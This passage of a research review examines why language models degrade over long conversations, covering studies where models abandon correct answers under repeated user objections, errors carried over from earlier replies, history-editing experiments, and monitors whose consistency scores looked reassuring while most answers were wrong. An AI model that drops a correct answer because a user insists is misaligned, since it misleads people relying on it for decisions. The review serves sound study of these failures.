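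GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and DeepSeek corrected every error when they got a second chance, so they could still answer correctly after being persuaded. DeepSeek ranked as the easiest to persuade, but mainly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers could not reliably interpret its replies, so the ranking is weak evidence that it changes its answers easily.

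Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the researchers call reverberation. Marvin Slepian, the senior author, warns that someone relying on such a model for an important decision could get either answer by chance. He also told University of Arizona News that the same problems remain after three years. The study can't establish that for current models, because all seven models it tested are at least a year and a half old and most are older.

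Reverberation also complicates tests that count how many objections a model receives before it changes its answer. If the count stops at the first reversal, a model that returns to the right answer in its next reply scores the same as one that never recovers. The first reversal, the final answer and the number of switches between them all matter.

Training may make models harder to mislead, but it could also make them reject good corrections. *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* (2026), from Singapore's public research agency A*STAR, describes Holistic DPO, which tries to avoid this. The method balances positive and negative examples of persuasion so that the model learns to accept good corrections and resist misleading ones.

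### Separating pressure from length

When a model abandons a correct answer after several objections, the cause could be the objections or the length of the conversation. According to the university's description of the Arizona study, the arguments grew more forceful as the exchange went on, so pressure and length increased together. A clearer test would be to make the same objection once near the start and once after 30 turns of unrelated conversation. If the model changed its answer equally often, length would not be the problem. Asking the original question again after those 30 turns, without objecting, would show whether the model still answered correctly.

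The other studies cover parts of this comparison. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, a single rebuttal was enough to change answers, so a long conversation is not necessary. MIRAGE added length without any dispute, and GPT-5 answered almost as well at 80,000 tokens as at 23,000. Kruthof's experiments with research proposals compared length and pressure more directly, and the jump in faults came with the user's pressure rather than with the extra turns.

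These studies used different models and tasks, so they can't show exactly how much of the effect comes from user pressure and how much from conversation length. They suggest that in a moderately long conversation, a strong model is more likely to abandon a correct answer because the user insists it is wrong than because of the number of messages. If so, starting a new chat would only partly help, because a user who still believes the total is 700 may well raise the same objection again.

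## Experiments that edit the conversation history

Models are less accurate on sharded tasks than on complete ones, but this comparison doesn't show which part of the conversation is responsible. To test whether the model's own earlier replies contribute, researchers take a finished conversation, keep the user's messages, change or remove those replies, and have the same model write its final reply again. If the new final replies are more accurate on average across many conversations, the earlier replies contributed to the loss.

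In the furniture example, this would mean deleting the reply with the wrong subtotal before the user asks about the lamp. The model would then have to add up the purchases itself and might notice that the user is over the limit. But the deletion would also remove the recommendation, so the model might not know which chair the user means.

These experiments keep the user's messages fixed, so they can't show how the user would have reacted to different replies. A regenerated answer can also differ by chance, so a careful experiment regenerates some answers from the unedited history too.

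### Real conversations with less history

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this on 350 real conversations of five to ten turns. GPT-5.2 and three small open models answered each user message after the first with five versions of the history:

- Full history: all earlier messages and replies
- Summaries: all the user's messages, with each reply cut to one sentence
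- Last exchange: only the previous message and its reply
- User messages only: a placeholder instead of each reply
- No history: only the current message

GPT-5 compared each answer with the one written from the full history. Answers written from a summary or from the last exchange alone stayed on topic about as well or better for all four models, and their overall quality was about as good or better for three. Answers written from the user messages alone were about as good or better in quality for only one model, and answers written with no history were clearly worse for all four.

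Summaries also made the typical answer about 25 percent shorter, so the judges' usual preference for longer answers can't explain why summaries did well. One of the researchers checked 80 of GPT-5's verdicts on quality and agreed with 74.

The models needed so little history partly because 36.4 percent of the later user messages were self-contained, such as a request to describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film. Another 30.5 percent gave specific feedback that a model could often follow by starting again from the user's messages. The rest were vaguer, such as "The second one is not working", and some made no sense without the earlier reply.

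The replies in these histories came from the original chatbots, so the experiment did not quite test how a model's own earlier replies affect it. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, two of the small models did better with those replies removed. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers when they could see their replies, so even a strong model can benefit from what it wrote earlier.

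### Errors and style carry over together

In one of these conversations, the user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting similar data points close together, and later for code using t-SNE, another such method. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code, which caused a bug. Without the earlier reply in the context, it wrote correct code.

Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. A model judge found it in 14.3 percent of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. The most common kind was following an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction (39 cases), then wrongly reusing code (30) and repeating false facts (27).

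Only six cases involved repeated habits of style or wordy reasoning. But the judge was looking for faults, and a reply that keeps the tone and layout of the previous one usually isn't faulty. Style may therefore carry over much more often than this count suggests.

Two other studies support this. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that each part of a new reply draws heavily on the matching part of earlier replies, as if the model were using them as a template. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rate how closely final answers followed the structure and steps of the previous reply. The resemblance was usually strong, and about equally strong for right and wrong answers.

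A model that imitates its earlier replies reproduces their fluency along with their mistakes, which could explain why the prose stays uniform as the reasoning gets worse. But none of these studies scored fluency separately, so they offer an explanation for the weak form of the claim rather than evidence that it is true.

Huang and colleagues tested whether any long text would cause the same problem by replacing the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The pollution disappeared in every case they retested. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologized for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies. The design of the test weakens this result, because the judge was checking for material carried over from earlier replies and the replacement text contained nothing relevant to carry over. The researchers also retested only the flagged replies, some of which might have been free of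 pollution on a second try even with the original replies in place.

Chen, Zhang and their colleagues also used GPT-4o to look for the cause of each wrong final answer, and it attributed at least 70 percent of them to earlier replies. Replacing those replies and scoring the new answers is a more direct test than relying on one model's interpretation of the transcripts.

### Replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged"

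Li and colleagues edited 2,973 of their sharded conversations, replacing every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model answer the final message again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the edit had large effects in both directions. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, it turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9 percent) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7 percent) into failures.

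The effect depended on the task and the model. Scores rose by 0.223 on software commands, where all five models improved, and fell by 0.133 on Python code, where four of the five got worse. Perhaps this is because draft programs often contain parts worth keeping, while early commands tend to contain guesses that the model must later discard. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 on average, while the other four models' scores rose.

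Deleting a model's earlier replies does not always harm its code. In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deleted the earlier replies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and its accuracy on code rose from 74.4 to 79.9 percent, although a difference that small could be chance. The gains on other tasks were clearer, from 16.8 to 54.5 percent on software commands, from 60.2 to 78.0 on school mathematics and from 38.2 to 43.2 on database queries.

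Placeholders can cause their own problems. In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) gave models a video and then revealed clues to a question about it one message at a time. Replacing the earlier replies with "Noted." helped four of six models, but Kimi-VL's accuracy fell from 20.8 to 7.9 percent because it also answered most of the final questions with "Noted." Something similar might explain part of DeepSeek's loss, but this is a guess.

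"Acknowledged" is also much shorter than a normal reply, so the gain could come from having less text to read. To test this, Li and colleagues repeated the word until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the short version raised scores by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068. This rules out the shorter transcript as the main reason for the gain and suggests that the gain came from removing the content of the original replies.

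The test can't rule out every effect of length. The researchers matched the number of words rather than tokens, and a repeated word may affect a model less than ordinary prose does. Sharded conversations are also short, so the result doesn't show what happens at 100,000 tokens.

### Changing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues then looked for the individual replies that lowered the model's scores. They chose 237 conversations in which the model had scored clearly lower than on the complete task. For each reply before the last, they replaced only that reply with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages, and had the model write new replies to them.

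In 63.7 percent of these conversations, at least one such edit raised the final score. This figure overstates the effect because each conversation got about six separate attempts, and since these conversations had already gone badly, a fresh attempt was more likely to help than to hurt. The results also varied when the researchers repeated 60 edits that had made a large difference. Only 43 had the same kind of effect, whether good, bad or none, in all three runs.

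The researchers therefore added a control for 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, in which they kept the original reply but still had the model rewrite everything after it. The edits raised scores by an average of 0.085 compared with this control. Of 219 edits, 57 did better than the control, 35 did worse and 127 made no difference. This suggests that some replies harm the result, but most could be kept or edited without changing it.

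It is hard to tell in advance which replies to remove. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no relation to whether replacing it helped, so deleting only the latest or the oldest replies would not work reliably. Huang and colleagues trained a program to decide when GPT-5.2 needed its earlier replies. The program cut token use by 13 percent with almost no loss of quality, but was not very good at predicting which version of the history would produce the better answer.

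### Seeing its own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mistakes in the conversation history lead to more mistakes. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number. At each turn, the user named a word and the model added that word's number to a running total.

If a model has a fixed chance p of getting each turn right, its chance of making no mistakes falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(p) turns, or about 69 turns if p is 99 percent. Qwen3-32B almost always got the first turn right, but its chance of making no mistakes fell below one half within 15 turns, so its mistakes were becoming more frequent as the task went on.

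To find out why, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. With an error-free history, small models still did worse than at turn 1, which shows that length itself lowered their accuracy. The largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But even these models made more new errors as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

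Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. This is encouraging because most current models can reason before they reply, but the result may not extend to ordinary conversations, where abandoning a half-finished plan is harder than ignoring a wrong total when adding one number. In the original sharded experiment, the two reasoning models lost about as much performance as the others.

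A single wrong number can also persist without causing any new mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B numbered a series of records for 8,000 steps without miscounting. When Serval raised one of its numbers by ten, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Adding one to the last number is a sensible step, just as adding the lamp to the latest total was. Stating the correct count before each message fixed the problem within two steps in every run.

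The model could also lose count without a planted error. It did so in all 20 runs when Serval put irrelevant text before each record. It lost count sooner when given a list of codes it had already seen, even though the list was shorter than the irrelevant text, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

Models differ widely in how much a wrong answer in the history lowers their accuracy. When Suresh and colleagues planted one, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the video questions fell from 44.6 to 15.7 percent, but GPT-4.1's fell only from 48.2 to 46.0 percent.

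Suresh and colleagues also tested how much models still used the video. They blanked out the frames that showed the relevant events and compared the results with blanking out the same number of other frames. Blanking out the relevant frames lowered scores by an extra 15.0 points when the model got all the clues in one message, but by only 5.7 points in a conversation. Deleting the model's earlier replies from the conversation raised this difference to 13.7 points. The models had apparently been relying on their earlier replies instead of checking the evidence, which was still in the context.

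### Starting again when the model is unsure

If old replies cause trouble, software could remove them when a conversation seems to be going wrong. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, used the model's uncertainty as the warning sign. They measured it with entropy, which is low when the model strongly favors one next token and high when it spreads its probability over many:

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

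P(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum covers all possible tokens. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. ERGO averages the entropy over all the tokens in a reply. If the average rises by more than a set amount from one reply to the next, the model rewrites the user's messages as a single prompt, and a new instance of the model answers it without the old replies in its context.

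Khalid and colleagues report an average gain of 56.6 percent over ordinary sharded conversations. GPT-4o's score rose from 51.4 to 75.6, close to the 79.2 it got when all the pieces came at once. Resets can't account for all of GPT-4o's gain. It reset about once every 51 pieces, and a task had about six pieces, so about one task in eight or nine involved a reset. Even if every reset had turned a complete failure into a success, the average would have risen by about 12 points, half the actual rise of about 24. The scores for ordinary conversations came from the original sharded experiment, so differences in setup may explain much of the rest.

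A comparison with other ways of timing the resets is more convincing because it doesn't depend on those older scores. With Llama-3.1-8B on software commands, resets based on entropy raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for resets every five pieces and 4.5 for random resets, and the entropy method used the fewest resets. Each test had only 50 questions, but uncertainty seems somewhat useful for deciding when to reset.

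Software that summarizes old messages may help mainly because of what it removes. In eight agent tasks, Wan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's average score was 54.4 with its full history, 68.8 with summaries and 68.9 when the software deleted most of the history at regular intervals. The deletions also removed what the agent had observed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's own replies.

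The user's messages can do lasting harm too. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) studied conversations in which the user had pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. Telling the model to start afresh left much of the effect in place. Removing the most forceful message reduced the paper's measure of the remaining effect from 0.462 to 0.408, and only removing all the messages that pressed the wrong answer brought it close to zero. A reset like ERGO's, which keeps the user's messages, could therefore carry the false claim into the new prompt.

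### The model's own words or the length

Three of these experiments give a rough idea of how much of the drop in scores during conversation comes from the model's earlier replies. The table shows how many points out of 100 the models lost when they received the task in pieces, and how many they regained without those replies.

| Experiment | Models | Points lost | Points regained | Share regained |
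|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Five text models | 19 | 3 | 15% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 17 | 52% |
| Suresh and colleagues | Four open video models | 12 | 7 | 59% |

These shares are approximate, especially for Zheng and colleagues, who scored the complete tasks and the edited conversations slightly differently. They are also net effects, because removing the replies removes useful work along with mistakes. This is why Li and colleagues could correct half the failures and still recover only 15 percent of the loss.

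Length seems to matter much less in conversations this short. Matching the replacement text to the length of the original replies made almost no difference, and the largest models in the running-total test were nearly perfect after 100 turns when their history was correct. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from spreading the request over several messages. In the video experiment, repeating the whole question at the end raised scores by 1.6 to 11.7 points, even with the old replies left in.

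The balance could differ in much longer conversations. Small models lose accuracy from length alone, and none of these experiments edited the replies in a conversation of 100,000 tokens or more.

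## Fluency and accuracy measured on the same turns

To tell whether fluency holds steady or rises while reasoning declines, researchers need scores for both from the same replies. Şenol came closest to collecting both in November 2026. He recorded which answers were right in conversations of up to 100 turns, along with three measures that software can calculate without knowing the right answer. Because a company can rarely check every answer, he wanted to know whether it could use those measures to detect that its chatbot was going wrong.

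### Forty-eight short problems

The first experiment used 48 of the sharded mathematics problems from Laban and colleagues, each split into four to nine pieces. Three models replied after every piece, ending each reply with a number or a statement that they needed more information. One version of the experiment included the model's earlier replies in its context along with the user's messages, and the other included only the user's messages.

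Keeping the earlier replies cut GPT-4o-mini's success on the final turn from 0.896 to 0.688, or from 43 problems to 33. Mistral-7B fell from 0.354 to 0.063. Llama-4 Scout fell from 0.958 to 0.854, a difference that could be due to chance. In 34 cases across the three models, the model solved the problem only without its earlier replies, and in 5 cases only with them.

Şenol fixed his analysis before collecting the data, so he could not have picked a favorable comparison afterward. The size of the effect is uncertain, though, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 35 points for GPT-4o-mini. Removing the replies also shortened the context, so the loss may not come entirely from the replies' content. However, the length-matched edits in the previous section make length an unlikely main cause.

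A user would notice some of the failures at once. For example, Mistral often kept asking for more information after the user had supplied the last piece.

### One hundred turns of bookkeeping

For the second experiment, Şenol built CDR-Stream, a set of 100-turn conversations about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers and project milestones. Each user message reports some events and asks one question. In his example, one message reports a delivery of 40 crates of a certain part to warehouse B, and the next asks how many the warehouse now has. A program called a solver keeps an exact ledger of every event and calculates the right answer at every turn.

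He also set the difficulty separately for each model. Before the conversations began, he tested each model on single questions at 12 levels of difficulty. He called a level "easy" if the model got roughly 75 to 92 percent right, and "hard" if it got 35 to 65 percent right. Some conversations stayed easy or hard throughout, while others changed difficulty at scheduled turns.

Three models each went through 30 conversations in two versions. In one version, the model received the full transcript. In the other, it received a state summary, made up of the solver's current ledger and the new message. The table shows the share of correct answers.

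| Model | Transcript, turns 1–5 | Transcript, turns 6–20 | Transcript, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Harder questions can't explain the collapse, because it also happened in the conversations where the questions stayed easy. In those conversations, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was between 0.10 and 0.14 with the transcript and between 0.82 and 0.86 with the summary.

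The difficulty of the question stays fixed, but the work needed to answer it grows with the conversation. To answer a question about warehouse B at turn 80, the model must combine every delivery, transfer and correction in the transcript, or reuse a total from one of its earlier replies. Suppose a model updates a total correctly 90 percent of the time and never repairs a mistake. After 20 updates, its total is right only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). This is a rough picture, because the questions in CDR-Stream move between items, but it shows that accuracy can fall sharply without the model getting worse at any single step. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem in their running-total test by scoring each step separately.

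Corrections also make requests harder, even when the whole request is in a single message. Chen and colleagues found that mentioning a proposed change in such a message lowered accuracy by 5.7 points if the user accepted the change and 7.5 points if the user rejected it.

### Three replies that agree on 75 crates

The three measures come from RQEval, a set that *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) developed for single questions. Each runs from 0 to 1. Two require the model to answer the same message several times from the same context. In the 100-turn conversations, GPT-4o-mini gave three replies at each turn.

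- Consistency: the share of pairs of replies that give the same final answer. Three replies make three pairs, so the answers 65, 65 and 75 score 1/3.
- Coherence: one minus the average rate of contradiction between neighbouring steps of a reply. A small language model trained to recognize contradictions judges each pair of steps.
- Stability: the average similarity between pairs of replies. A program called BERTScore matches the words of one reply to the closest words in the other, taking their context into account.

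None of these measures compares a reply with the ledger. Suppose warehouse B held 25 crates before the delivery of 40, but the model had earlier stated 35. The right answer is 65. If all three replies add 40 to 35 and report 75 crates in almost the same words, consistency is 1, stability is close to 1, and coherence should be 1 because no step contradicts the next.

The results for GPT-4o-mini with the full transcript look much like this.

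| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency rose between turns 6 and 15 while accuracy halved. In the last 20 turns, 64 percent of the pairs agreed, but only 8 percent of answers were right. At most about 8 percent of all pairs could therefore have agreed on the right answer, which means at least seven out of eight agreeing pairs agreed on a wrong one.

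On isolated questions, agreement between repeated answers is a sign of accuracy. Şenol and colleagues tested seven models on four sets of questions, and across the 28 combinations accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with consistency and 0.57 with stability. An engineer who learned from such tests to trust answers that agree would be badly misled by turn 80 of one of these conversations. Şenol suggests that the growing transcript makes replies more anchored rather than more erratic, which fits the evidence that models use their earlier replies as templates. With 80 replies in the same format in the context, three new ones are likely to resemble each other whatever number they contain.

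The coherence scores are harder to trust. Most answers in the first five turns were right, yet coherence was only 0.54, which means that the check found many contradictions between neighbouring steps. In the earlier study, DeepSeek-V3 got 90 percent of its school mathematics answers right, but its coherence was only 0.68. Correct arithmetic rarely contains that many contradictions, so the check probably flags ordinary steps in a calculation as contradictory. It also gives the maximum score to any single-sentence reply. Across the 28 combinations, coherence had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.08), and Phi-2, a small model, had the highest coherence and the lowest accuracy. The small drop from 0.54 to 0.47 is therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-4o-mini's reasoning stayed coherent.

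### Why the alarms failed

Şenol applied standard statistical alarms to these measures. One of them, CUSUM, adds up deviations from a normal level and goes off when the total crosses a threshold. He tried to set the thresholds so that at most 5 percent of conversations with steady difficulty would cause a false alarm. An alarm on another measure counted as an early warning only if it went off before the accuracy alarm in more than one model.

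An alarm triggered by falling stability can't detect a failure during which stability rises. One triggered by changes in either direction would go off, but it wouldn't show whether the answers had improved or worsened.

The alarms also had no period of stable accuracy to use as a baseline. With the full transcript, accuracy started falling at the first turn, even in the steady conversations that were supposed to define normal behavior. Most versions of the alarm on accuracy could not meet the 5 percent target at any threshold. Alarms on the other measures detected at most 11 percent of the scheduled changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

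Part of the failure came from the design of the monitor. It averaged 20 turns at a time and discarded the first 20 averages, so it could not go off before turn 40, although the first scheduled change came at turn 34. Şenol later removed this delay and tested the alarms on the conversations with state summaries, where accuracy didn't collapse and only the scheduled changes remained to be detected. The accuracy alarm caught 13 to 15 of the 18 changes, depending on the model. The coherence alarm caught 5 to 8, and it went off first in only 4 of the 14 conversations in which both alarms went off. He did not test stability or consistency because he had not collected repeated replies for those conversations.

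On the short problems, too, none of the three measures taken before the final turn had a detectable relation to whether the model would fail, although consistency was available for only 29 of the 48 problems. A fourth measure recorded how often a model was still asking for information when the same model, without its earlier replies, was ready to answer. This measure was somewhat better than chance at identifying models that would still be waiting for information on the final turn, but mostly because those models were already slower to answer than they were without their earlier replies.

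### How much one conversation can reveal

Even a monitor that knows which answers are right can miss a substantial decline, because 20 answers are a small sample. Şenol works out the smallest drop that an alarm on average accuracy can reliably detect. If p₀ is accuracy before the drop and p₁ is accuracy after it, the drop δ = p₀ − p₁ must satisfy:

δ ≥ (z₁₋α σ₀ + zᵦ σ₁) / √(mW)

W is the number of turns in the average, and m is the number of conversations that the monitor combines. Each σ is √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong answer. The two z values, taken from the normal distribution, are 1.645 for a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and 0.842 for an 80 percent chance of detection.

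Suppose accuracy starts at 0.8, so σ₀ is 0.4, and the monitor averages 20 turns of one conversation. If accuracy drops by 0.24 to 0.56, σ₁ is about 0.50. The right side is then (1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.50) / √20, which is also about 0.24. This is the smallest drop the monitor can reliably detect, so it would usually miss a drop from 0.8 to 0.7.

Combining six conversations lowers the limit to about 0.10, and combining 18 lowers it to 0.05. These figures assume that the monitor checks only once and that answers are independent. Checking at every turn from 34 to 100 while keeping the overall false-alarm rate the same raises the limit for one conversation to 0.38. In simulations, the alarms Şenol used reliably detected only drops of about 0.5 in a single conversation.

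The formula explains why the alarms missed many scheduled changes, which lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3. They missed the collapse for a different reason: the drop of about 0.5 was large enough to detect, but it came before the monitor had a baseline for normal accuracy. A company could avoid this problem by taking the baseline from short conversations, or by asking the same question again in a fresh context and comparing the answers.

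### Sending the ledger instead of the transcript

Over all 100 turns, the state summary raised accuracy by 0.52 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.55 for Llama-3 70B and 0.59 for Gemma 3 12B. With the summary, accuracy fell when the questions became harder and recovered when they became easier, which never happened with the full transcript. The summary also cut the input at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred.

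This is good evidence that when software can keep an exact record of a budget or a stockroom, it should send the model that record rather than leave the model to reconstruct it from the conversation. Sending the record also saves tokens.

The gain is much weaker evidence about why the model did so badly with the transcript. The summary removes the model's earlier replies, shortens the context and supplies correct figures, all at once. It also contains the results of most of the arithmetic. In the warehouse example, the ledger already gives the balance, so the model only has to calculate the latest step. The solver-guided repair of logic puzzles, which kept a ledger of conditions but left the puzzle for the model to solve, brought smaller gains. A third version with only the user's messages would have shown how much of the loss came from the model's replies, but Şenol did not run one for the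 long conversations.

He also expects a summary written by the model to work less well than one from a solver. If the model had wrongly calculated that warehouse B holds 35 crates, it would write 35 in its summary, and the error would then look like an established fact.

### Old models and narrow tasks

The stability and consistency curves come from GPT-4o-mini alone, because the research budget did not cover repeated replies from the other two models. All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Şenol tried to include Gemma 4 31B, a newer open model, but it did so well even on extra-hard questions that he could not set a suitable difficulty. That suggests the collapse would come later or be smaller in a current model.

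Results from stronger models also support this. In the running-total test of Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 did far better than the other models that reason before answering. *World Agent* (2026) tested newer models on updating a simulated world over many rounds. From the first round of its easiest level to the last round of its hardest, the completion score fell from 0.91 to 0.59 for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, from 0.88 to 0.68 for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 0.94 to 0.77 for Qwen 3.8 Max. These losses are real, and the harder tasks must account for part of them, but none is close to a fall from 0.6 to 0.1.

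The tasks are also narrow. Ledger questions have exact answers, which makes accuracy easy to score, but most conversations involve less arithmetic and more judgment. In an open-ended conversation, one early mistake may make fewer later replies wrong.

The larger problem for the question of fluency is that nobody rated the writing. Three clumsy replies can be as similar to each other as three polished ones, so the rise in stability is not evidence for the strong form of the claim. The study does show that a set of plausible quality measures can look reassuring while nearly every answer is wrong. This supports the weak form only indirectly, because the study doesn't show that the prose stayed good.

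### Scores for conversation and procedure

Shi, Gao and colleagues (2026) did rate the language. In *SAGE*, they had 27 models act as customer-service agents in six settings, with another model playing the customer. At each turn, the agent had to classify the customer's situation, follow the company's procedure, choose an action and write a reply. Software scored the agent's logic against the procedure. Three model judges gave the reply a chat score for its language, human tone, usefulness, compliance with instructions and likely effect on customer satisfaction.

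The table shows the average scores, out of 100, at turns 1 and 15.

| Setting | Logic, turn 1 → 15 | Chat, turn 1 → 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Property services | 63.9 → 55.5 | 64.6 → 62.8 |
| Telephone packages | 68.0 → 62.9 | 57.8 → 58.9 |
| Airline refunds | 60.7 → 55.7 | 63.1 → 63.2 |
| Shop refunds | 67.5 → 66.6 | 64.6 → 66.2 |
| Deliveries | 58.9 → 60.7 | 62.0 → 61.4 |
| Online education | 67.5 → 75.0 | 65.1 → 65.5 |

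Logic scores fell in four settings while chat scores moved by less than two points, which fits the weak form. Chat rose in three of those four, but only by 0.1 to 1.6 points, which is too small to support the strong form. Logic rose in the other two. Averaged over all six settings, logic fell by only 1.7 points and chat rose by 0.1, so the choice of setting matters more than the number of turns. Some conversations probably ended before turn 15, in which case the later averages cover a different mix of customers.

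The chat score is also a poor measure of fluency. It includes usefulness and compliance, which should fall if the advice gets worse. But the judges saw only the written reply, not the action the agent chose. An agent could write "I'll take care of that for you" and then choose the wrong action without lowering its chat score. The replies averaged 30 to 45 characters, which is too short to show much about fluency.

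Hostile customers had a larger effect than long conversations. The average logic score fell from 69.2 with the most cooperative customers to 59.8 with the most hostile, while the average chat score fell only from 63.1 to 61.2. In the delivery setting, logic fell from 84.0 to 54.5 and chat rose from 55.2 to 63.6. However, the hostile customers also brought different problems, and this comparison does not measure the effect of conversation length.

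Two other studies found that conversation and content can improve at different rates. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of medical consultations, models asked more relevant questions when they had more turns, but extending a short interview barely improved their diagnoses. Accuracy stayed level rather than falling, so the result fits neither form of the claim. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, covers only three turns. Most systems scored lower at the second turn and recovered at the third, with longer replies that contained proportionally less new information.

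### The closest case for rising fluency

Only one of these studies reports a clear improvement in the writing alongside a large fall in accuracy. In *Reasoning Is Not All You Need*, Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues (2025) simulated 2,284 conversations about mental health. GPT-4o played patients based on 181 medical exam cases, and either OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1 replied. R1's rate of exactly correct diagnoses was 29.6 percent lower in conversations with 10 to 15 messages from the model than in those with 5. Both models scored better in longer conversations on readability and on a measure called "conversation flow and correctness".

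This result compares different conversations rather than earlier and later turns of the same ones, so it doesn't establish the strong form, though it resembles it. The model could spend longer gathering information from a patient whose case was confusing, and confusing cases are harder to diagnose however long the conversation lasts. The model also gave its diagnosis partway through, then discussed treatment and responded to the patient's feelings. Those later messages lengthened the conversation but can't have affected the diagnosis.

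The writing scores have similar problems. A model gets a higher flow score for covering all five stages of a consultation in reasonable depth, which is easier with more messages. The score also depends partly on logical consistency, so it doesn't separate fluency from reasoning. For readability, Chandra and colleagues used the SMOG index, which uses the number of long words to estimate how much schooling a reader needs. Comforting a patient usually takes fewer long words than explaining a diagnosis, so a conversation with more comforting messages could score as more readable even if the model wrote no better.

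## Why average text probability can improve while answers get worse

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and predictable text is usually fluent. But perplexity averages over every token in the reply, and whether the answer is right may depend on only a few of them.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

To score a text, software shows it to a model one token at a time and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets "I really like", and the software looks up the probability of "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have large losses. Cross-entropy, also known as log-perplexity or simply loss, is the average over all the tokens, and perplexity is its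 exponential. For a text of T tokens:

- Cross-entropy: L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)
- Perplexity: PPL = exp(L)

The term after Σ is the log-probability of token t given all the tokens before it. Natural logarithms give a loss in nats. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, uses base 2, which gives bits, and explains that the total is the fewest bits that could store the text for someone who has the same model.

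Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to the successive tokens "really", "like" and "chocolate". Their losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30 nats, which average 1.07, for a perplexity of 2.9. This is about the same average uncertainty as choosing among three equally likely tokens each time.

### Eighty rewritten sentences

The rank correlation of 0.94 in *ContextBench* is good evidence that cross-entropy can track fluency, but it comes from a small and unusual sample. Four methods rewrote a sentence in a short story to make a particular word more likely later. Five people rated 20 sentences from each method from 0 to 5, and their ratings agreed closely.

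With 80 independent sentences, the 95 percent interval would be about 0.91 to 0.96, so chance is a smaller concern than the range of quality, which was far wider than in chat replies. The sentences' ratings covered the whole scale, and one of the methods could produce a sentence like "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Any reasonable measure would rank that below normal English. Ranking replies that would all score 4 or 5 is much harder. The sample also had no long replies or conversations.

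*ContextBench* accepts only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, the range its researchers observed in human writing. It sets a lower limit because repetitive text also scores well.

### Why later text is easier to predict

More context usually makes the next token easier to predict because it rules out possibilities. At the start of a conversation, the next sentence could be about anything. By turn 20 of the furniture conversation, the model has seen the desk, the spending limit and the layout of its own replies, so another sentence about staying comfortably within the limit would hardly be a surprise. For an ideal predictor, this is a theorem. If H(X | A) is the average uncertainty about X given A, then knowing B as well can't increase it:

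H(X | A, B) ≤ H(X | A)

Real models can do worse with more context, so researchers measure its effect. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) describes a method in which a model predicts each token from only the previous K tokens, and researchers average the loss over a set of documents. Plotting the average loss for different values of K shows how much the extra context helps.

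Perplexity rises sharply when the text becomes longer than the model can handle. *Giraffe* (2023) found this beyond about 2,000 tokens with the original LLaMA, an early open model from Meta. At lengths the models could handle, though, perplexity was less sensitive than a retrieval test to how well they used the context. A sudden rise in perplexity is therefore a useful sign of breakdown, but flat or falling perplexity doesn't rule out a gradual decline.

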